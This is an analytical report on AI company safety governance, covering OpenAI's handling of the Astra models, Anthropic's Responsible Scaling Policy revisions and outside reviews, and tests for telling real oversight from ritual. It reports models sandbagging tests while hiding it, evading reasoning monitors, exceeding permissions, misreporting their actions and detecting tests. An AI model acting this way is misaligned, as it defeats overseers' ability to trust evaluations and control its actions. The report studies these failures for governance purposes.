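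According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of the same month. OpenAI denied this to The Next Web, but did not dispute that senior staff in existing teams now handled biological and cyber risks separately. It said they all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team since February, moved to work on self-improving AI.

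The Next Web fairly presents the arguments for and against a central team. Under the old arrangement, one team could see all the risks together, and outsiders knew whom to hold responsible. But other people can send their warnings to a central team and then forget them, and specialists who work beside the engineers may catch problems sooner. Research on technology firms' ethics staff supports the argument for working beside engineers on timing, since staff who joined a project early had more influence. It also suggests a danger in that arrangement, because they had little power over the managers whose products they were reviewing.

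### Slowing down for Astra

Within about a week of the reported split, OpenAI faced the kind of decision the team had existed to prepare for. On the evening of August 6, after several days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the cyber capabilities of an upcoming model, Astra. It published the conclusion the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. (Anthropic had made a broader promise to pause training in some circumstances, which it later withdrew.)

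The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 document does not contain that standard and lists safeguards only for High models, so OpenAI had to write the Critical ones while it was deciding what to do with Astra.

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. On either of two readings, its rule required less than the word "halt" suggests. On a strict reading, the rule did not apply yet, because OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical. On a looser reading it did apply, but the halt needed to last only until OpenAI had specified the stricter controls, some of which it announced the same day.

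OpenAI did stop some valuable work. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The two-week pause was partly a response to the Hugging Face breach, so the Astra rating can't explain all of it.

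Some of the new rules shifted the burden of proof, making uncertainty a reason to stop. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. The monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By contrast, when testers had doubts about a GPT-4o update in 2025, leaders treated uncertainty as a reason to continue.

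OpenAI seems to have decided early that it would release Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on August 10, three days after the announcement, that the company was pausing parts of its work on Astra but would eventually release it. So the review could affect the release date, the safeguards and who got access to what, but probably not whether Astra came out. By Jen Gennai's account of their role, the reviewers of Google's Bard could affect much less.

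On August 28 OpenAI restarted the large training run. On September 1 it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said the safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

### Whether the rating was honest

The rating is evidence in OpenAI's favor. To count as Critical, a model must be able, without human help, either to find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. In one test, Astra spent 29 hours finding flaws in a web browser and combining them into an attack. That version lacked some of the browser's usual defenses, so the testers asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours.

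Irregular, an outside security firm, got results that OpenAI could have used to argue for a lower rating. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 hardest-style challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not break into any fully hardened target. It also failed all seven challenges in the top category. OpenAI chose the stricter rating anyway, though it meant more work, less freedom in development and more annoyance for customers. (A company may also gain something by announcing that its model is dangerously capable, but it could have said so without accepting the restrictions.)

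The review also changed how OpenAI released Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI added a system that can stop a customer's task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) concluded from the slowdown that the release had not been automatic.

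It is unclear how long the review delayed Astra, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. Astra launched less than four weeks after the first warning. If OpenAI had planned to launch in mid-August, the review delayed it by a little under three weeks. If OpenAI had always planned on early September, it lost little time, though it did a great deal of extra work.

In testing, OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules, but better at hiding its reasoning from the systems that monitor it. When testers told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test and hide that it was doing so, it usually succeeded. OpenAI concluded that if the model did this without being told to, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." A model with that ability could make its safety test results look better than they should.

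Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tested how easily people could monitor Astra, had limited time and could not finish testing the model as an agent. OpenAI's staff were similarly short of time with GPT-4o, which they had a week to test. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 9, six days after the launch, to explain the limits of its alignment tests more fully. The update cautions that a model isn't shown to be reliable just because no failures were observed. The people who approved the launch may have known all this already, but the public did not when the model came out.

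### Who approved Astra

According to the system card, an internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. This is the procedure in the 2025 framework, and leadership and its advisers appear to have agreed.

There is much less public information about the directors' committee, which had the power to stop Astra's release. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its three posts about Astra before the launch or in its launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026). Managers may well have briefed the committee, since they are supposed to do so for a major model, and it would be odd if nobody had told the directors about the company's first Critical rating. Some of August's delays may even have been the committee's idea. But there is no public statement that it approved the release,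 asked for changes, or discussed the matter at all.

After the release, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and has since tested advanced models for the US government. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions." He remains a government adviser but will take no part there in matters concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

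The appointment doesn't give the committee any new power. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the board of the business. But the committee depends on reports from management, and he can probably tell when one has left out an important test, which most corporate directors could not. Toner caught the missing approvals for GPT-4 by asking for documents, and a director who knows the subject well is more likely to know which ones to ask for.

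### The cancelled model

On September 28, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. People expected a major improvement, especially in how well the model handled tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

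Jain, the head of safety, said the new model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, one tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other tested whether it accurately reported its actions. The Wall Street Journal, which reported the cancellation, described the model as more deceptive.

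This is the clearest documented reversal in the cases so far. OpenAI had finished GPT-6.1 Astra and planned its launch, then dropped the plan because of its own test results. The model was supposed to run OpenAI's main products, ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. By contrast, Microsoft's refusals concerned police contracts and one feature of one service, Axon's drone did not exist yet, and OpenAI had several other reasons to shelve erotic chat.

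After the GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception block a launch, and in September 2026 it did so by cancelling a release. But the promise also covered evidence that was only qualitative, and the cancellation doesn't test that part, because Jain could point to evaluations in which the model had done worse. The Model Behavior team had no such numbers in 2025, and a similar team might still fail to stop a launch today.

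It is not clear who made the decision. Under the framework, the chief executive or a designated deputy makes the final decision about a launch, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Jain explained the decision publicly, but she may not have made it. The company may also have been applying a separate standard, because the two faults differ from the dangers that the High and Critical ratings measure, and the framework treats a model's good behavior mainly as one of several possible safeguards. The case is strong evidence of the safety staff's influence at OpenAI if Jain recommended cancelling and Altman reluctantly agreed, but much weaker evidence if product managers had already decided that the model was not good enough.

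### What came out in November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, about seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company said the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. If GPT-6.1 was worse than GPT-6 at staying within its permissions, these results suggest that OpenAI used the time to fix at least one of the faults.

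The other fault, models misreporting what they did, may not have gone away completely. In two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This is a similar problem, though OpenAI may have measured it differently and found it less serious. The company added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced the omissions. It also reported in the system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading the systems that read its reasoning.

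GPT-6.1 did worse on two evaluations and OpenAI cancelled it, but the company released GPT-6.2 with extra instructions even though it did worse on some measures. So OpenAI did not require a new model to equal the old one on every safety test. There may be a good reason for the different decisions, such as the size of the declines or how easily the company could correct them. To check, outsiders would need to know how far GPT-6.1 fell short and what score would have been enough. A standard that OpenAI can describe only after seeing the results could easily let other considerations influence the decision.

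OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes protections in three stages: containing models during research, testing their alignment and watching them closely when employees use them, and guarding against misuse and misbehavior after public release. OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The second stage is the newest. Since the breach, a model has had to pass an alignment check before employees can use it widely. This check covers some of the danger that a check before public release misses.

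### Other reasons to stop

OpenAI made all these decisions under outside scrutiny. After the breach, House Democrats demanded answers from the company, a British regulator said it was monitoring the problem, and the head of Hugging Face called for laws that would force AI companies to disclose such attacks. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. If it had released GPT-6.1 and the model had then broken into another company's systems, OpenAI would have found it very hard to explain why it had ignored its own tests.

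OpenAI said its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Both explanations can be true. Only tests could have shown that GPT-6.1 was worse than GPT-6 at reporting its own actions, but outside pressure may have made executives more willing to act on the results. That would fit Short and Toffel's finding about surveillance by regulators, and it means the company might not make the same choice under less outside pressure.

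OpenAI also had a commercial motive. A coding agent that uses apps without permission and misreports what it has done is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and businesses would soon complain. Ethics staff at technology firms had the most success when they could present a concern as a defect, which was easy with these faults. A model that customers loved but safety staff feared, as with the flattering GPT-4o, would be a harder test.

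OpenAI also gave up less by cancelling the model than it might appear. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two related models, Sol and Luna, on September 22, so customers already had something new. It was also producing models quickly enough to offer a better one within weeks. The cancellation could still be genuine, because being able to replace a bad model quickly is a sensible reason to drop it. But OpenAI has not yet had to cancel a model when it had no replacement coming and a rival was taking its customers.

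Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that during August's slowdown, OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing some models more slowly, and OpenAI was pausing some work, but neither was stopping.

### Rules that OpenAI can rewrite

Even if the framework works, OpenAI decides which dangers can block a release. When it revised the framework in 2025, it removed persuasion, the category in which GPT-4o had scored highest in 2024, at the top of the permitted range. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies were better suited to it. That may be right, but a high persuasion score would no longer stop a launch under the framework.

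The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has released such a model, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met most of them. Its launch summary for Astra does not mention the clause.

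In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical. On August 7, 2026, it said that Astra might already be Critical, and on August 18 it still described the update as future work. On September 1, it judged Astra by its own 2025 definition of Critical and decided that the safeguards it had developed, largely that summer, were good enough.

Nobody outside OpenAI knew enough about Astra to write these rules in August, and the changes that month made them stricter. The concern is that OpenAI may face pressure to loosen them in a later revision. The Safety Advisory Group advises on proposed changes, but leadership decides, as it does for releases.

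California and European Union law now make it a little harder for OpenAI to weaken its rules quietly. To comply, OpenAI maintains a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company's lawyers run the process for updating it, and they must present any material change to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" and publish it, with reasons, within 30 days. The framework doesn't explicitly require the committee's approval, and the public may learn of a change only after it takes effect. Still, OpenAI would have to explain a weaker rule in writing, and California's attorney general has already sued the company for allegedly failing to follow its own policies.

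The bodies that review models also need employees to tell them what is wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that they had acted within the working norms of the time, and that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They wrote that staff had previously felt free to disagree openly and consult outside experts, but now had to guess what was allowed. They denied being the source of a leak to the press.

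The letter gives only one side, and the company may have had good reasons for the dismissals. But Korbak had been working on why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and both he and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. These are the problems the advisory group most needs to hear about. If the people working on them become cautious about raising them, even because they misunderstand why three colleagues lost their jobs, the group and the committee will have less information to act on, though their powers will be unchanged.

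## Anthropic's published reviews and changing commitments

OpenAI keeps the work of its board's safety committee confidential, while Anthropic publishes criticism of its own risk assessments from both employees and outside evaluators. Outsiders can therefore compare written objections with what Anthropic did next. But Anthropic has rewritten the rules its reviewers apply, and in February 2026 it withdrew a promise that could have required it to stop training a model.

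### Who can object to a release

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 leaves the main decisions to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Every three to six months, in-house experts write a Risk Report on the company's models and collect colleagues' criticism of it. Amodei and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The officer appears to have a veto, since the officer's duties include approving such decisions. Using it would mean opposing the chief executive, and the policy doesn't explain what happens if they disagree.

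The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually receive the report and the internal criticism after the two executives have approved the report. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they appoint some of its directors, eventually a majority. The board and the trust must give their own approval only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from rivals' models. An extra check is sensible there because a company could use this argument to excuse almost anything.

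Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. The trust can't cancel a release itself. It can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive, but this is slow and suits a general loss of confidence better than a dispute about one model.

At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full Risk Report, so many people could notice if the public version left out something important. Staff can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

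The timing is less favorable to objectors. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, although it separately analyzes the risks of significantly more capable models. When the policy requires a full outside review, the reviewers get the report after the two executives have approved it, and within a week of when the board and the trust receive it. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

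### A trial run on models already in use

Anthropic first tried this kind of review in 2025, with a report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the report, as did METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's summary (2025), Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe.

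Besides the complete report, METR received a draft of the internal team's review and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. The draft let METR see what Anthropic's own critics thought. But METR had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith, and it did not think its methods would work against a developer trying to game the review.

Anthropic largely agreed with both reviews, though it did not accept every concern, and it listed possible improvements to the report and its safeguards in an appendix. It said that more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but that it preferred to publish promptly rather than wait for consensus on difficult questions. It released both reviews with the report, which is more useful to outsiders than a text everyone had agreed on, because that would have hidden the points reviewers disputed.

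Opus 4's deployment was never in question. The report covered evidence up to August 20, and Anthropic finished it on October 26, about five months after customers began using the model. Anthropic had already decided that the model was below the threshold at which its policy would require such a report, and called the pilot "not currently load-bearing" (Anthropic, 2025). The pilot was a rehearsal and Anthropic presented it as one, so it was not dissent theater.

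### How reviewers changed later reports

By February 2026, Anthropic found it harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) wrote that doing so took more subjective judgment than the company would like. The company therefore published a sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

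METR reviewed the version dated February 11 and then a revised version dated March 3. It expected Anthropic to make similar revisions to the public text, and it added an appendix on how its two reviews differed (METR, 2026). METR had seen five passages that the public could not, and it said Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions.

The first company-wide Risk Report, also from February, went through the same process in the spring. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood on April 27 and another that took account of the changes it expected. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence. But it pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and that this could be dangerous too. It also recommended that Anthropic survey more employees about their use of its models and word the questions better.

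In these two cases, outsiders can compare an early version with a later one and see what the reviewer said in between, which they can't do for Microsoft's reviews or Meta's chatbot standards. However, the reports that changed were about models Anthropic had already released, and neither review led to a documented delay.

In its next Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of this assessment, which is hard to count as independent because the assessment is about whether Claude can be trusted.

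METR's review of the same part of the report was fairly brief, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the company did neither, and its comments led only to small changes that didn't alter METR's conclusions. A veto can make a reviewer cautious even if the company never uses it. Anthropic would have no veto over the full outside reviews described in its policy, and those reviewers could publish anything except confidential information.

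A sharper disagreement followed in November over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The policy's threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In August, the company had told the public that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two but described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from the private report's figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

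METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models in use on July 15 had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. The two sides were not far apart, but Anthropic chose the public wording, and when an estimate is that close to the threshold, "less than two" sounds much safer than "about two."

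METR could report this disagreement but could not fully explain it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR was free to disclose the redactions, but readers still had to take METR's word for its conclusion, much as they had taken Anthropic's.

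### A security rule changed before Opus 4

Anthropic's willingness to publish criticism matters less if the company can relax a rule when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards called ASL-3, which included protection against theft of the model. On May 14, about a week before the release, it changed that security standard. The old version required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new version exempted any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised.

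Anthropic said the standard was meant to address the danger of large numbers of people using an unguarded model to help make weapons. It said these people were more likely to bypass the model's safeguards than to obtain a stolen copy, and that few employees would be able to steal one. The company called the change minor and recorded it in a public changelog.

This is a reasonable argument about the danger. A critic would point to the timing, since a company that couldn't meet the old standard would also have had a reason to change it that week. But a company might notice a mistake in a rule only when it is about to apply it. Anthropic's explanation doesn't settle which happened, because it covers why the extra protection was unnecessary, not whether the company could have provided it.

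An earlier change was similar. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one favored frequent tests over thorough ones. Both times, the company gave a defensible reason for making a rule easier to meet. It has also tightened some rules, for example by giving the trust more power over outside reviews.

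### Withdrawing the promise to pause

The revision of February 24, 2026 went much further, dropping Anthropic's promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That promise would have required Anthropic to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could develop safeguards. The new policy separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said the company could not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

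Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen."

Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably powerful model, or strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe while Anthropic lags behind them. The first condition is unlikely to hold with a rival as close as OpenAI, and the second requires Anthropic to know a good deal about other companies. In April, after readers found part of the policy unclear, Anthropic added that it was also free to pause in any other circumstances.

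*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of nine complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate. One was about the lost promise, and another was that a document Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy contained nothing binding about models the company used internally. Amodei replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility. He also argued that what Anthropic had done for safety at its own expense outweighed the faults Calvin found, citing its strong safeguards against biological weapons and its support for a California AI safety law.

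Those decisions may well have been expensive, but they don't replace the promise. Before February, a reviewer who thought the safeguards were inadequate could point to a rule that required the company to stop. Now a reviewer has to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that stopping is wise, and they can answer that rivals would carry on. If that answer is a major part of their case, the board and the trust have to approve the decision. That requirement partly makes up for the lost rule, though the decision would still be a matter of judgment.

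*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by policy analysts at GovAI, points out that Anthropic could also use one of the new reports to signal that the risk from the industry was unacceptably high, even if Anthropic decided to proceed. The public would learn of the danger, but Anthropic would not have to act on it.

### Holding back Mythos Preview

Six weeks after dropping the promise, Anthropic held back a model anyway. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the *System Card* (2026) called the company's most capable model to date. Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of organizations, mainly for defensive security work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amodei later listed the delay among the decisions that had cost the company money.

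The policy probably didn't require this decision. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks. So Anthropic showed that it would restrict a valuable product without a rule requiring it, which supports Amodei's case for flexibility.

The restricted release is weaker evidence that an internal objection can change a plan. The public accounts don't identify a reviewer who opposed a general release, or an earlier launch plan that Anthropic abandoned. Executives may have wanted a restricted release from the start. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer reversal.

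The original restriction also lasted only about two months before a system of separate versions replaced it. In June, Anthropic (2026) released a new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of its powerful capabilities. Fable was the version for the general public. The purpose of the original delay may have been to allow for this change.

Anthropic also had no plan to release a stronger model, which its August Risk Report called Model 2. Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how far a model could substitute for its researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives several possible reasons for keeping the model internal. It might be specialized for the company's own work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up competitors if released. Keeping it internal would count as a safety decision only if the reason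 was danger.

Keeping a model internal doesn't remove the danger. In its policy, Anthropic considers near-term sabotage most likely from models that AI companies use heavily themselves, because those models could affect how the companies train and test later ones.

### The threshold Anthropic reached

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 between Risk Reports, so METR's reviews of the August report did not cover the model. The company rated the risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes settings as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed suspicion of testing more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic said this made the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. Reviewers would have similar difficulty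 with any report that relies on such tests.

The card said that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, Anthropic said in an investor filing that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the card was about one model, while the filing was about the company's overall pace and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

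Five days earlier, METR had published its view that the threshold might already have been crossed in July. Its criticism may have influenced the decision, since its researchers had been studying Anthropic's private data. But before METR's review came out, the company had already said in a November 2 filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic had revised its definition of the threshold twice that year. In July it specified that a steady rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, which made the threshold harder to reach. But if the company had been trying to avoid reaching the threshold, it probably would not have announced four months later, based on forecasts, that the threshold had been met.

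The announcement showed what the February revision had changed. In the 2025 policy, a dramatic acceleration of AI development was one of the thresholds that required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy without adequate ones. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold doesn't require a pause, but it commits the company to a list of projects, such as recording all critical AI development work and searching the records for security threats. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

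Even the outside review requirement may not apply yet. It applies when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has said only that it has crossed the threshold as a company, not that any particular model has.

### Doubts among the staff

On November 24, Axios reported much broader worries in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). Many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

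OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither company disputed in its reply that the employees are worried.

The report is hard to reconcile with the published reviews, in which Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. They may describe different models, because the August report covered those in use on July 15 and the employees were talking about newer ones. People may also tell a reporter things they wouldn't put in a formal review. The employees could be wrong, and "many" could mean a small share of two large companies. But if the worry is common inside Anthropic, its next Risk Report should contain some sign of it, since the policy requires the authors to collect internal criticism.

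Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei announced the pause in an essay. The employees' doubts may have influenced the decision, but they are unlikely to be the only cause, because he had been calling for slower development since September.

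The pause applies to releases, so employees who want training to stop have not gotten what they asked for. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable," but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Since no rule required the pause, the executives who began it can end it whenever they judge that the safeguards are good enough.

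Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. They may be able to examine the models that the pause keeps inside the company. METR could not do this when it reviewed the August report's misalignment section, working from the text alone. The July policy gives outside reviewers no power to stop work on a model.

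## Proposed tests for telling influence from ritual

Giving evaluators more access to a company's models doesn't show whether their objections change anything. Scholars, prosecutors and bank supervisors have suggested tests for telling working checks from decorative ones. A company can pass any one of these tests while ignoring its reviewers, so it helps to know how each test fails.

### What would happen if the office closed

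Biddle and colleagues judge an ethics office by its power, meaning its ability to make others do something they would not otherwise have done. They borrow a 1971 theory by Hickson and colleagues, in which a unit has power when other units depend on it. To have power, an ethics office needs to meet three conditions to at least a small degree. It must cope with an uncertainty that matters to the company, such as how regulators or the public will react to a product. It must be hard to replace. It must also be central, meaning that its work connects with the work of other units and that the company's main business would quickly suffer if the office stopped its work.

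One way to apply these criteria is to imagine the company closing the office tomorrow. If Google had cancelled its 2019 council's four meetings a year, no engineer would have had to change plans. If Microsoft closed its Office of Responsible AI, teams would have nobody to clear their sensitive projects, and some launches would presumably wait until somebody else took over.

Even a real closure can mislead about a team's influence, because others may take over its work. OpenAI reportedly disbanded its Preparedness team about five weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra. The release suggests that the team wasn't central, but somebody clearly did its work, since the company rated Astra Critical in between. A test based on closures should check whether anyone still does the job with the same standing, whatever the team is called.

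A bigger weakness is that an office can use power for any purpose. Biddle and colleagues argue that a powerful office must be at least somewhat effective in making AI more ethical, but this doesn't follow. Suppose an office prepares the documents that regulators require before every launch. It meets all the criteria, because closing it would halt every release and nobody else knows the rules as well. It could still approve every launch. A company could also pass the test by routing more paperwork through its ethics office.

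Biddle and colleagues recognize much of this problem. They describe a powerful office that protects research subjects while covering up misconduct elsewhere, another that is too small for the company it monitors, and a third that upholds its principles except when a deadline is close. For comparison with the third, they cite the report of Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India. In all three cases, the company could still be ethics washing.

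The criteria can also miss real influence. Axon could have closed its first ethics board without disrupting any product, yet it disconnected its social media tool after the board objected. The members' reputations probably gave the board influence that these criteria don't measure.

Biddle and colleagues also list questions that a journalist, auditor or regulator could put to a company. Some establish whether the office does anything specific, such as forbidding certain data or uses. Others concern its power: whether some projects need its approval, whether it can refuse, and whether it ever has. The rest cover its budget, its staff's qualifications, who can dismiss them, and whether former employees may criticize the company. This last group is meant to reveal offices that have power but lack resources or serve the wrong people.

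They add a rule for companies that won't answer. A company that advertises its ethics office takes on a duty to answer serious questions about it, so silence or a link to marketing material is reason to suspect ethics washing, though not proof. The rule favors companies with good communications staff, who can describe an approval process without mentioning that it has never produced a refusal. Zico Kolter's unwillingness to say whether his committee had ever stopped a release would also count against OpenAI, even if confidentiality helps the committee do its job.

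### Questions from prosecutors and bank supervisors

American prosecutors have a similar problem when a company under investigation says it had a good compliance program. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) requires them to find out whether it was only a "paper program." Most of the suggested questions are about staff, money and authority, but one is about results, namely whether any deals were "stopped, modified, or further scrutinized as a result of compliance concerns."

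To answer, a company has to name a specific deal, and prosecutors can demand the documents behind it. Asked a similar question about safety, OpenAI could point to GPT-6.1 Astra, and Microsoft could point to the California police.

However, a company can easily answer yes to this question. An extra meeting counts as further scrutiny, the company can give up a small deal it barely wanted, and one case in ten years is enough for a truthful yes. The guidance partly addresses this by having prosecutors ask how the company responded to specific concerns, which might reveal the ones it rejected. But prosecutors usually ask after something has gone wrong, and they are looking for crimes, while many objections to AI products concern things that are legal.

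The September 2024 text was still guiding assessments in spring 2026, according to the consultancy Forensic Risk Alliance. JD Supra's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that a newer policy applies one set of enforcement rules to the whole Justice Department and that effective compliance programs remain central to it.

Banks use statistical models for tasks such as estimating losses. A bad model can lose a bank a lot of money, so bank supervisors want qualified people to question it, which they call "effective challenge." In 2011 the Federal Reserve wrote that effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence."

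Checking competence, independence and influence separately helps diagnose a weak review, because a reviewer can have two of these and lack the third. The person who built a model understands it but has a reason to defend it. An outside professor may understand the model and have no stake in it, but be unable to get a response from the company. OpenAI's testers were competent enough to notice that a GPT-4o update felt off and had no obvious incentive to approve it, but they had too little influence to stop it.

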